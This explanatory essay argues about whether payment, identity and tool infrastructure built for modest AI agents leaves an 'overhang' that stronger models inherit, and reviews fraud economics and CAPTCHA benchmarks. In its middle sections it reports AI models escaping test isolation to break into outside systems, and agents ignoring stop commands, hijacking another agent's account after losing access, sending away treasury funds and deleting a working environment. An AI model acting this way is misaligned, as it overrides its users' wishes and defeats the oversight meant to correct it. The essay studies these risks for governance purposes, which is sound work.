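# Infrastructure Built for Weak AI Agents and Inherited by Stronger Ones

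## What AI agents need from the world around them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions in an open environment, such as buying goods, editing files or making phone calls, rather than only answering questions. Most of today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents need more than a good model to act. To buy something, for example, an agent needs a web page it can open, an account it can use, a means of payment and a business that will take its order. Over the past two years, companies have begun to build payment systems and identity schemes specifically for agents, along with common formats that connect models to other software.

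Such systems can outlast the models companies built them for. When a developer replaces the model behind an agent with a more capable one, the new model can immediately use the existing accounts, connections and cards. Whether this makes the arrival of stronger AI more dangerous or gives people more control over it depends a good deal on how the systems work.

### A model, a loop and some tools

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the harness, a layer of software that turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The harness gives the model a prompt, carries out the action the model selects, feeds back the result, and starts again. It also supplies tools and a memory that carries work over from one call of the model to the next. A tool is a function outside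 the model that the agent can call to read, analyse or change something, such as searching a shop's catalogue or sending an email.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a chatbot deals only with its user, while an AI agent deals directly with services such as a flight-booking site. An agent can also work from a loosely worded request, whereas an ordinary computer program needs exact instructions.

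How much a model can do depends heavily on the harness. In one programming test that Gertler and colleagues cite, the same model solved one of 50 tasks in one harness and six in another, though nobody equalised the computing power that the two harnesses used. In a better controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, a single package of changes to the harness raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model.

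An agent's access matters as much as its skill. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes an agent's action space, the set of things it can do in the world, from its autonomy (how far it gets without human direction) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. The agent's tools determine its action space. ChatGPT can reach a user's files on Google Drive only if the user turns on a dedicated Drive tool or gives it the necessary login and either a browser or a way to run code. Tools also determine what harm an agent can do. Even if training leaves a model with a tendency to misbehave, an agent with only analysis tools can at worst mislead its user, while one with tools for sending email or editing databases can do damage directly.

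AI safety researchers call this kind of access an affordance. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, and gives internet access as an example. Email accounts and digital wallets are also affordances. Affordances determine which of its abilities a system can use at a given moment. For example, a model that is able to manage a bank account can't do so without a login. Apollo Research therefore recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances, as well as when a developer trains a new model.

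Access can also make up for a lack of skill. Floridi and co-authors have long used "enveloping" to mean reshaping an environment until limited intelligence is enough to operate in it. Much of what companies now build for agents fits that description. A more capable agent can operate in such an environment even more easily.

### One subscription, renewed two ways

Suppose a person asks an agent to renew a magazine subscription before it lapses and to pay no more than $80. If the publisher has only an ordinary website, the agent must use the site much as a person would. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for a feature that gives the chatbot a browser on a remote computer, describes the steps.

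The agent opens the publisher's page and clicks through to the account section. The site requires a password, and the agent pauses. A separate model checks the login request for signs of phishing. The person then types a username and password into a secure form, which passes them straight to the remote browser, so the agent's own model never receives them. If the publisher texts the person a code, the person enters that as well. The agent continues in the logged-in session, picks a plan and reaches the card form. OpenAI's design has the agent ask for confirmation before a payment or any other step that would be hard to reverse. The login stays valid for later tasks until it expires or the person clears it.

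The agent may not get that far, because websites can refuse automated browsers and OpenAI leaves that decision to them. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that security measures on some sites prevented any login, and that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, required human help. The designers of the publisher's checkout didn't have agents in mind. They assumed that a person with a phone would receive the code, and that whoever typed in the card number had the right to spend the money.

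Now suppose the publisher has built for agents. It offers a tool for renewing subscriptions, which takes an account number and a choice of plan and returns a price and a receipt. The agent finds and calls the tool through a tool protocol, a common format that lets any model use outside software, so it doesn't have to read a page or click a button. The main such protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent presents its own credential instead of a password and a phone code. This credential shows whom the agent is acting for and what it may do. The agent also presents a payment mandate instead of filling in a card form. The mandate is a record of the user's permission, and might name the publisher, the $80 limit and an expiry date. The payment company can check the order against the mandate before any money moves, and the user doesn't need to be present.

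Parts of this second route already exist. In June 2026 Visa said it had built its payment network into ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), this let agents buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa, whereas the company's earlier attempts had covered a single retailer or a small group of enrolled ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reports that Visa supplies card credentials tied to a specific agent, a way to identify the agent, and real-time authorisation. The reach was narrower than the announcement suggests. Global News reported that agents could use the cards only at merchants OpenAI had approved, with built-in spending limits and a customer's approval for each transaction during the trial stage.

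ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States in November 2026, sits between the two routes. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, a payment token replaces the card details. The agent helps to prepare the purchase, and the person reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks websites to make sure they do not block agents by accident, and says that fraud-detection systems must learn to recognise an agent's legitimate purchase. Some retailers have instead banned agents from their sites (Steele, 2026).

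The renewal uses several layers of infrastructure. The tool layer determines what the agent can do. The browser, the older route, has wider reach because it opens almost any site, while the publisher's tool only renews subscriptions. The identity layer establishes whom the agent acts for and who is responsible for its actions. The payment layer moves the money and can cap the amount. A fourth layer, for dealings between agents, is needed only if the publisher also uses an agent, perhaps one authorized to offer a discount to a subscriber who is about to leave. The two agents would then need a shared way to exchange offers, and each side would want some assurance that the other will honor the agreement.

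### Enabling agents and governing them

The term "agent infrastructure" comes from Chan and colleagues, who define it as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate and influence how agents interact with their surroundings and affect them. They contrast it with work on the agent itself, such as training a model to follow instructions. They compare that work to driver training, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that shape what happens when many drivers of uneven quality share a road. They consider both necessary, because training alone can't settle how agents from different makers will deal with one another, or who pays when an agent causes a loss.

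They give this infrastructure three functions:

- **Attribution** ties actions and other information to particular agents, their users or other parties. If the agent renews the wrong subscription, the publisher can find out whose agent it was. Identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that can answer for them, belongs here.
- **Interaction** covers the ways in which agents deal with others. Examples are a separate channel for agents' traffic, a layer of oversight through which a person can reject an action, and protocols for communication between agents.
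- **Response** means detecting harmful actions and putting them right, for example by reporting an incident or by a rollback, which voids or undoes the mistaken renewal.

Chan and colleagues leave out the systems that an agent needs for its basic operation, such as memory and cloud computing. This suits their aim of encouraging work on parts that the market might neglect, but it makes their scope too narrow for the question of what a stronger model inherits. The remote computer that runs the agent's browser and keeps its saved logins is close to basic operation in their sense, and a new model could use it on its first day. Their catalogue of nine types of infrastructure also has no entry for payment systems, although a wallet expands what an agent can do more than most things on the list.

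Infrastructure for AI agents includes enabling infrastructure, which lets agents do more, and governing infrastructure, which lets people trace, limit, stop or reverse what agents do. One system can serve both functions. For example, a card credential tied to a single agent lets that agent shop, and it also lets the bank trace the agent's purchases and cancel the credential. If the user instead pasted an ordinary card number into the conversation, the agent could shop just as well, but the bank would have a much harder time telling the agent's purchases from the user's.

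The harness is part of the agent rather than the infrastructure around it, since each agent has its own, but it still matters for governance. Gertler and colleagues observe that attributing an action to an agent first requires identifying the system that acted, which is a particular model in a particular harness. A credential that names only the user or the product will look the same after the developer changes the model.

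### Weak compared with what

Interest in this subject comes partly from proposals to stop the development of the most powerful AI while allowing the rest. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the most acute danger comes from systems that combine strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such systems can carry out complex, multi-step tasks without significant human oversight, handle a wide range of tasks, including ones they were not specifically trained for, and match human experts. Aguirre would block systems that combine all three properties at or above top human level through limits on computing power, strict liability for developers, and a requirement that national authorities approve safety plans before training. He would ban systems that exceed 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use, until an international agreement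 lifted the ban.

Systems that lack one of the properties would face lighter rules. One of Aguirre's examples is a capable but limited personal assistant that is general and autonomous but "weak", meaning roughly that it performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks. Its developer could claim ordinary, fault-based liability instead of strict liability. A system strong in two properties would still need registration, independent audits and a documented case for its safety, but companies could keep building it. Aguirre welcomes general systems at human but not superhuman level in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Keep the Future Human.

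An assistant of this kind needs a mailbox, a login and a card. Because it is limited, it struggles with an awkward checkout, and its maker has a strong reason to get the checkout changed. A policy that held AI at this level would therefore leave strong commercial demand for agent infrastructure. Its main provisions cover computing power, liability and the safety of AI systems, so they would do little to shape what banks and merchants build. The infrastructure could also make the policy's limit on autonomy harder to apply, because Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily *make* it perform complex tasks unaided, and every new tool and payment system makes that easier.

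The word "weak" also needs care, because the agents that companies call assistants have improved quickly. In January 2025, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents had difficulty with interfaces made for people. In December 2026, OpenAI opened Dots, its personal agents, to ordinary paying subscribers around the world. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot can notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or notice that a recently bought television has become cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that they will soon have their own email addresses.

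Stein examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools and found that those that change something, rather than just fetch or analyse information, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which show what people installed but not how often agents called the tools.

Judging by Aguirre's own examples, fewer and fewer AI systems may count as weak. The essay, from March 2025, lists OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence, and the company has since replaced that model several times. A product can also look weaker than the model inside it. Gertler and colleagues recount that in July 2026, during internal security tests without the safeguards of its public products, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and into outside systems. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards,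 a public product's harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. That figure comes from one company and one test, but it suggests that an agent's apparent mildness can depend heavily on the harness and instructions around it.

"Weak" is therefore best read as a relative term. For any piece of infrastructure, the weak agent is the one it was built for, and a successor is any more capable agent that later uses it. The Dots of December 2026 are successors when they use the MCP tools that developers published for agents in late 2024, and weak agents when they use the wallet that OpenAI and the card companies have just built for them.

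## The overhang argument, premise by premise

"Overhang" has several meanings in debates about AI. Here it means a surplus that builds up while something needed to use it is missing, and that people or AI systems can use quickly once the missing piece arrives. The worry is that companies building infrastructure for today's modest assistants are creating such a surplus for a much more capable model.

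### Kinds of overhang

The best-known kind of overhang concerns computer chips. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. The owner of the first such system could soon run many copies of it on existing machines. If the software came first, while the hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would stay rare for a while.

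"Compute overhang" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it as a synonym for hardware overhang. Others mean that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs, or that one or two new insights would allow human-level AI on far less computing power than today's largest runs use. Some have complained that using the term without defining it will mislead much of the audience. They also object to the popular reading that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, because that claim means little unless the speaker says how good the software is.

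OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "overhang" in another sense, for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. To estimate this gap, the company compared how much reasoning the model did for subscribers on the same plan. Heavy users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. This shows that use is uneven, but not how far it falls short of what the tools can do, and OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. OpenAI's remedy is for people and countries to delegate whole tasks to AI instead of only asking it questions.

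OpenAI describes a gap in which the world lags behind the model, whereas agent infrastructure could put the world ahead of the model. Both gaps can exist at once, and work on one affects the other. For example, when a company connects its databases to today's models so that staff will use those models fully, the connections also remain in place for later models.

Infrastructure overhang is the extra harm a successor could do on arrival because infrastructure built for weaker agents is already in place. It equals H(S, I₁) − H(S, I₀), where H(S, I) is the harm that a successor S could do with infrastructure I before people have time to adapt. I₁ is the infrastructure S finds, and I₀ is what it would have found if nobody had built anything for weaker agents.

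The baseline I₀ includes every website, bank account and online service that exists for people and ordinary software. Harm that the successor could do under both I₀ and I₁ cancels out. The difference is negative if I₁ contains governing infrastructure that prevents more harm than the new tools and accounts make possible.

### Five premises

A policy like Aguirre's would block the most capable systems and allow limited assistants. An opponent could object that the permitted assistants create a market for agent infrastructure, so everything a stronger system needs will be ready when the rules lapse or a developer breaks them. The same reasoning applies where no such policy exists, since developers release better models every few months. The argument rests on five premises.

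| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| 1. Permitting weak agents pays for infrastructure that would otherwise come later or not at all. | Companies would have built most of it at about the same time for ordinary software. |
| 2. The infrastructure works for any later model. | Tools and credentials stop working when the model changes, until someone approves the new one. |
| 3. Access, and not only skill, limits the harm an agent can do. | A skilled agent does as much damage with few tools and accounts as with many. |
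| 4. A successor could not easily manage without the infrastructure. | A strong model gets the same results through ordinary websites, or obtains access by itself. |
| 5. People could not withdraw or tighten the infrastructure in time. | Operators can cut agents off soon after a warning, at a cost they are willing to bear. |

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If premise 1 is false, the infrastructure may still be dangerous, but a ban on weak agents would not have prevented the danger. If premise 5 is false, the danger lasts only until somebody reacts. Premise 2 is plausible at first sight, because tool protocols are meant to let any model call any tool. Stein adds that many agents run on the same underlying model, so one faulty update could cause failures in many places at once.

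Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. The argument requires that a lack of access limits a capable agent, but also that the agent isn't capable enough to get that access without help. It therefore applies best to a moderately capable model, one that could do serious harm with the right accounts and tools but could not easily obtain them.

### What companies would have built anyway

Programs communicated over the internet long before language models did. A company that wants outside software to use its service publishes an application programming interface (API), a documented set of requests that another program can send. Payment companies have offered APIs to online shops for years, and shops can charge a stored card for a subscription without asking the customer to approve each payment. A tool for agents may be little more than one of these older requests with a new label.

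Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, measured how often MCP servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools, rely on existing web APIs. They selected 116 established servers from Anthropic's official catalogue whose vendors also publish a web API, and for 114 of them they could trace each tool to the service behind it. In 101 of the 114 (88.6%), some or all of the tools called the vendor's existing API. Of the 87 servers that relied on it entirely, 80 did nothing substantial beyond passing requests along. One of GitHub's tools keeps the names and options of the older API request almost word for word.

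The selection inflates this figure because it left out vendors with no public API. Of the catalogue's 279 working code repositories, 165 came from vendors with a public API. If the same proportion holds for the less popular servers, a little over half of the catalogue relies on ordinary web APIs.

The version for agents also usually offers fewer operations than the original. Among 42 MCP servers that Mastouri and colleagues could compare with a machine-readable description of the API, the median server offered 19% of the available operations. Slack's API has more than 200 methods, while its MCP server has eight tools. Developers left out deletions more often than look-ups, and omitted nearly all the operations that manage logins and permissions. An agent that can write code and has an API key can ignore the MCP server and use the whole API.

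Ordinary software still drives much of this work. Postman's *One in Four Developers Now Design APIs for AI Agents* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 5,700 developers and other API professionals. Only a quarter of developers designed APIs with agents in mind, while 83.2% of respondents built their software around APIs to some degree. Postman sells tools for building APIs, so its respondents probably use APIs more than most. Agents are used mainly for software development, which accounts for 90% of MCP server downloads, according to Stein. Programmers already had command lines and shared code repositories before agents arrived.

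Premise 1 could still hold if agents cause infrastructure to be built several years earlier, but for tools the gain looks more like weeks. Mastouri and colleagues wrote a program that turns an API's description into an MCP server, and tried it on about 80 real APIs. Of the tools they sampled, 76% worked immediately and 94.2% worked after automatic repairs to the descriptions.

People also build tools quickly. Stein found that somebody had published an unofficial Google Calendar server by 5 December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. A strong model in a world without MCP servers could probably write many of the ones it needed.

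It could not so easily give itself permission to use them. In the generator that Mastouri and colleagues built, the only manual step is that a person must supply the login details. Agents do seem to need something new for this kind of permission. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the Agentic Economy* describes a digital wallet that can prove who its owner is and authorise payments, but the owner has to approve each transaction with a face scan, so an agent that shops alone needs a payment mandate instead.

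Chan and colleagues note that protocols tying agents to users could extend existing login systems such as OpenID. But banks and merchants still have to accept the new credentials and agree on who pays when an agent makes a mistake. They would have little reason to start doing this without agents on the market.

Business software is a mixed case. According to PPC Land's *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents* (2026), Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, launched more than 100 tools and skills in April 2026 so that agents could work without a browser. Salesforce says it decided two and a half years earlier to rebuild its platform for agents, so agents were clearly the reason for the investment. It is less clear how much the company opened to them, because it promises "everything" in one part of its announcement and "the capabilities your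 agents need most" in another.

Most of the value lies in the customer records, approval chains and business rules that Salesforce's clients had built up over the years for their own staff. Agents gave Salesforce a reason to open a new way to access these. The agents also inherit Salesforce's existing permissions and compliance controls, which help govern what the agents do.

Chan argues in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* that private companies have strong incentives to build whatever makes agents more useful to customers. That includes ways to deal with websites and other agents, as well as spending limits and undo functions, since people prefer agents they can control. Companies have less incentive to build systems that protect everyone else, such as monitoring shared between companies or "circuit breakers" that suspend agents' activity in an emergency.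 Sales of weak agents could therefore fund extensive access to websites and other agents, but not some of the safeguards that would matter most when a stronger model arrives.

Weak agents do little to support some infrastructure because they have no use for it. Chan and colleagues give the example of commitment devices, which help agents make binding agreements and are most useful once agents can negotiate complex ones.

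Other parts of the infrastructure were built before there was much demand for them. A trade article, *The Agentic Finance Stack Is Built but Not Much Runs on It*, reports that competing systems for very small payments between programs carry little traffic so far. a16z crypto's *Agents are starting to operate real systems* says that identity, rather than intelligence, is now the bottleneck for an agent economy, and recommends blockchains as part of the answer. a16z crypto invests in blockchain companies, so this is partly a sales pitch, but it also shows that investors are paying for what they expect agents to become. They might invest less if they believed that governments would permanently limit agents to modest capabilities.

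Weak agents also give companies a reason to put up barriers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) reports that infrastructure providers have begun to block AI agents by default. Pattison (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, complains that laws and terms of service let platforms block agents or degrade their access, often in secret, and rarely distinguish a malicious bot from an agent acting with its user's authority. Both papers argue for a more open web, but their complaints are evidence that the market for weak agents produces barriers as well as access. Stronger successors would run into those barriers too.

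Premise 1 is therefore weak for tools but much stronger for delegated authority, meaning the credentials, payment mandates and commercial agreements that let an agent sign in or spend money when nobody is watching.

### Access and skill

Whether that authority matters depends on premise 3. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) make a policy case for restricting access in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research report about situations in which people can no longer contain the harm an AI system is doing. They argue that researchers don't agree on which abilities would let a system escape control, what those abilities consist of, or how strong they must be to pose a threat. Governments and companies can limit a system's access without first settling these questions.

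The playbook recommends considering three things outside the model: its deployment context (the task and the setting), its affordances, and its permissions, which determine what it may do with those affordances. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site and read posts but not have permission to publish any. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that controls cloud accounts can assign itself more resources or widen its own privileges. They advise giving each system only the access its task requires, after considering what else that access would make possible.

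The playbook treats its advice as temporary. Tight limits make an AI system less useful, so economic and strategic pressure will favour looser ones, and a more advanced system might persuade people to grant it access or find a way around the restrictions. The result would be what the playbook calls a state of vulnerability, in which a system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. Agent infrastructure can supply the access before any model has the ability. The case is theoretical, however, and the playbook does not measure how much harm a given restriction prevents.

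Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posted conversations and screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system appeared to act against its user's wishes, conceal what it was doing, or both. Most of the harm was slight or easy to reverse. The paper attributes this to agents working mainly with code and data at the time, where backups and version histories are common.

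Agents with control over more valuable things did more damage. One agent managing a cryptocurrency project's treasury sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for far less, and the token's price fell by 60%. A coding agent at Amazon's cloud business decided to delete and recreate a working environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that how much harm an agent does depends on both its tendency to misbehave and the tasks and resources people entrust to it. They expect the same tendencies to do much more harm as agents gain access to financial systems and critical infrastructure.

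Posts on X are a skewed sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave. The worst cases may have been mistakes rather than deliberate deception. That distinction hardly matters for premise 3, because a confused agent with access to a treasury can lose as much money as a deceptive one.

Some of the incidents count against premise 4, though. After an operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, one agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. A different agent, which was supposed to retrieve a verification code, ignored repeated commands to stop. It used its owner's address to sign up for the email service AgentMail, created an inbox and began to obtain an API key. These are single reports, but they suggest that agents can sometimes widen their own access, and that services for agents can make this easier.

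### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how access and skill combine. Suppose a fraud has one step that requires skill and three that require access, such as opening an account, getting through a login and moving the money. The chance that an attempt succeeds is s × a³, where s is the chance of passing the skill step and a is the chance of passing each access step. Now suppose new infrastructure raises a from 0.5 to 0.99.

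The infrastructure raises a weak agent's success rate (s = 0.01) from about 0.1% to about 1%, and a strong agent's (s = 0.6) from 7.5% to 58%. Both rates rise by the same factor, nearly eight, but in a thousand attempts the weak agent commits about eight more frauds than before and the strong agent about 500 more.

The added risk is nearly invisible while only weak agents exist. A regulator who compared fraud figures before and after the infrastructure appeared might find no change and reasonably conclude that it was safe. For the same reason, the mild harms in *Scheming in the wild* don't show whether a large overhang is building up, since we would expect them either way.

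The size of the effect depends on some convenient assumptions, including that the agent gets only one try at each step. If failure has no consequences and the agent can try each access step four times, a 0.5 chance of passing a step rises to 0.94. The strong agent then succeeds 49% of the time without any new infrastructure, and the overhang shrinks from 51 percentage points to about 11. These obstacles protect people mainly when failure has consequences, such as the bank locking the account.

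The calculation also relies on premise 4 by assuming that skill does not help with access. If the strong agent could get through each access step 90% of the time on ordinary websites, it would already succeed in 44% of attempts, and the infrastructure would add only 14 percentage points.

The example also includes no safeguards. If the payment company could recognise and stop 87% of the strong agent's otherwise successful frauds, the success rate would fall back to 7.5%, its level before the infrastructure existed. If it could stop more than 87%, the overhang would be negative.

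### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs were common, the history of technology should contain some. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good examples. He was asking about hardware, specifically whether AI would leap forward after a government pause of some years during which chips kept improving.

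Heninger examined several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, most of them on costs and production. An overhang would appear as steady growth, then a pause with an outside cause, then a rapid return to the old trend thanks to better inputs. The nearest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and during the pause engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds rose very quickly for two years but never quite reached the earlier trend, and then progress stalled again.

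Other candidates fitted less well. Optical cable capacity stopped growing for a time and then caught up, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved. Heninger could not find comparable figures for the cost of alcoholic drinks, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

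Heninger offers three tentative explanations. Temporary bans tend to last, or to be replaced by stricter rules than existed before. Bans also drive away investors and skilled workers, and although the investors might return quickly, the workers would take longer. Finally, a pause reduces demand for the inputs to AI development, such as advanced chips. AI developers buy a large share of the world's supply, so chips would improve more slowly if development stopped.

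That last explanation does not carry over to infrastructure under a policy that stops strong agents and permits weak ones, because customers would keep paying for improvements to wallets, credentials and tools. Heninger's near miss is similar. The aviation industry paid for the jet engine, and racing cars, which made up almost none of the market, later used it. This is only one case, from a field with tiny budgets, but it is the closest to a successor using what weak agents had paid for.

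The explanations about lasting rules and lost investment apply better here. If licensing replaced a limit on strong agents, a successor would arrive under conditions instead of all at once. Investors hoping for far more capable agents might spend less on infrastructure while the limit was in place.

The two kinds of overhang also differ in what would count as an example. Heninger's graphs track performance, cost and output, while an infrastructure overhang concerns potential harm. Such an overhang also doesn't require a pause, since an ordinary release could produce one if the new model were much more capable than the last. A closer comparison would be networks built for one technology and later used by another, as when telephone lines began to carry internet traffic. Heninger did not look for this kind of reuse. The search results are a reason to doubt that AI would leap ahead after a pause,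 but they are little help in estimating how much access existing infrastructure would give a new model.

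## CAPTCHAs, manual checkouts and other accidental safeguards

An agent shopping on an ordinary website may have to solve a CAPTCHA, wait for a code to reach someone's phone, or fill in a card form that differs from shop to shop. Nobody built these obstacles with agents in mind, but they are part of the baseline in the overhang calculation. The more they protect people, the more harm new infrastructure can add by letting agents avoid them.

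Incidental friction is an obstacle to automated action that nobody designed as a safeguard against AI agents. A bank's fraud check, by contrast, is deliberate. The bank counts the bad payments that get through and updates the check when criminals change their methods. A card form is meant to collect a card number, but it also slows down a program placing 10,000 orders. Nobody at the shop is responsible for preserving that delay, so nobody is likely to object when a redesign removes it.

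| What the obstacle demands | Examples | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of being human | CAPTCHAs, checks for human-like browsing | Models that see and click as well as people |
| A scarce token | A phone number, a payment card | A cheap supply of tokens |
| Time | Queues, office hours, paper forms | Instant online service |
| Human attention | A manual checkout, a clerk who notices an odd order | Automatic ordering and approval |

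CAPTCHAs are a borderline case of an accidental safeguard. Their designers wanted to keep programs out, but they had spammers and fake accounts in mind, not programs acting for real customers. Phone codes are similar, since many sites use them to limit fake accounts.

One task can involve several of these obstacles, as the magazine renewal on an ordinary website did. A more capable model solves the puzzles more easily, but skill alone doesn't give it a second phone number or let it reach an office that is closed on Sunday. Infrastructure that removes the need for scarce tokens, waiting or a person's attention could therefore add more to the overhang than a way around CAPTCHAs would.

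### Why a few cents can stop a scheme

The previous section's example covered how many fraud attempts succeed. Whether anyone makes those attempts depends on what each one costs. Suppose a scam pays $50 and works once in 1,000 tries. Each attempt is then worth five cents on average, so an obstacle that costs the scammer ten cents per attempt makes the scam unprofitable. An attempt is worth making when p × V > c, where p is the chance of success, V is the payoff and c is the cost of trying. At ten cents per attempt, this scammer would break even with one success in 500.

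Even a ten-cent obstacle matters to a scammer, who has to pay the cost on every attempt. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the scammer pays $100 per victim, while an honest customer who signs up once pays ten cents.

Now suppose a better agent writes more convincing messages and succeeds once in 100 tries. Each attempt is worth fifty cents, and the same obstacle leaves a profit of forty cents. An obstacle can therefore stop working as a safeguard without anyone removing it. The cost of trying can also fall. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) observe in *Personhood credentials* that online deception has depended on human labour, which limited its scale and quality. An AI system that does this work cheaply lowers c and raises p.

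The scam is invented, but ten cents is a realistic price for getting past one common obstacle, the phone check on a fake account. Researchers at the University of Cambridge spent a year tracking what suppliers charge for this. The average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, according to Euronews (2025). The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) gives averages by platform, from $0.08 for Facebook to $1.02 for WhatsApp. If each success earned $50 and each attempt needed a new account, a scheme would lose money at the Facebook price if it succeeded less than once in 625 tries, and at the WhatsApp price if it succeeded less than about once in 49.

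Most scammers would use an account more than once, though. If a scammer can contact 100 people from a WhatsApp account before it is closed, the phone check costs about a cent per attempt. How quickly a platform closes bad accounts can therefore matter as much as the price of opening one. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the Cambridge study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

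Rules can raise these prices. The Cambridge researchers found that fake accounts cost much more to verify in Japan and Australia, which they attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. This is evidence that friction affects the price of abuse, but it doesn't show how much abuse the higher price prevents, because criminals may buy numbers from a cheaper country instead. Verification is most expensive for WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see the number and so its country, which fits that explanation.

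A better test would compare fraud in one country before and after it removed an obstacle. Instant bank transfers are an obvious candidate, because they remove the delay in which a victim might have second thoughts. But fraud could also rise for other reasons, such as more people banking online.

It is easier to find examples of what happens when an attempt takes almost no effort. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission took public comments online on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Adler and colleagues report that bots generated nearly 18 million of the comments, using methods far cruder than those today's AI allows.

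### How well people and AI systems pass CAPTCHAs

Conventional CAPTCHAs require a visitor to read distorted text, pick out matching pictures or drag a slider into place. As recently as May 2025, AI systems were poor at them. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) reports that people solved 93.3% of its puzzles and that every AI system tested did far worse. The system that was most expensive to run solved 5%.

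A year later the best models had nearly closed that gap on simple pages. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle on simulated websites. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90% on clean pages, 79.2% when the researchers added distracting content, and 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles.

Scores fell much further when the test also checked how a model reached its answer, for instance whether its clicks and drags looked plausible. On the eight kinds of puzzle with such a check, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. Watching how visitors behave may therefore keep out more agents than the puzzle itself does. Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce the full bot detection that real sites use, so their figures don't measure how often agents get through in practice.

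Small models can also become good at CAPTCHAs. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI systems on 4,000 conventional puzzles. Two people averaged 94.1%, while three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model, which anyone can download, scored 11.4% before the researchers trained it on such puzzles and 71.7% afterwards. An intermediate version solved 70.5% with one try and 86% with five, so a site that allows repeated attempts loses much of its protection. A commercial developer can train its model to refuse CAPTCHAs, but that doesn't stop somebody else from training an open model to solve them.

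The newest results come from puzzles designed to restore the gap between humans and models. In *TuringSpace*, published in November, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) consider conventional CAPTCHAs largely solved. They built 125 puzzles that require an understanding of three-dimensional space, such as moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. A program generates new versions of each puzzle, so a model can't memorise the answers.

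Three of the paper's authors, who had not helped build or review the puzzles, solved 94.1% of them, taking 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3%, and the best open model, Kimi K3, 32%. On one of the three test sets, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% when the researchers let it reason for as long as it could. It was less consistent than the human players, solving all three versions of a puzzle in 58.4% of cases, compared with their 84.8%.

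Ding and colleagues chose puzzles that people find easy and took the human score from three researchers, who don't represent the general public, so that score is probably higher than ordinary visitors would achieve. They also told the models that solving the puzzles was permitted. The models' scores therefore measure their ability to solve the puzzles, not how often they would agree to do so on a real website.

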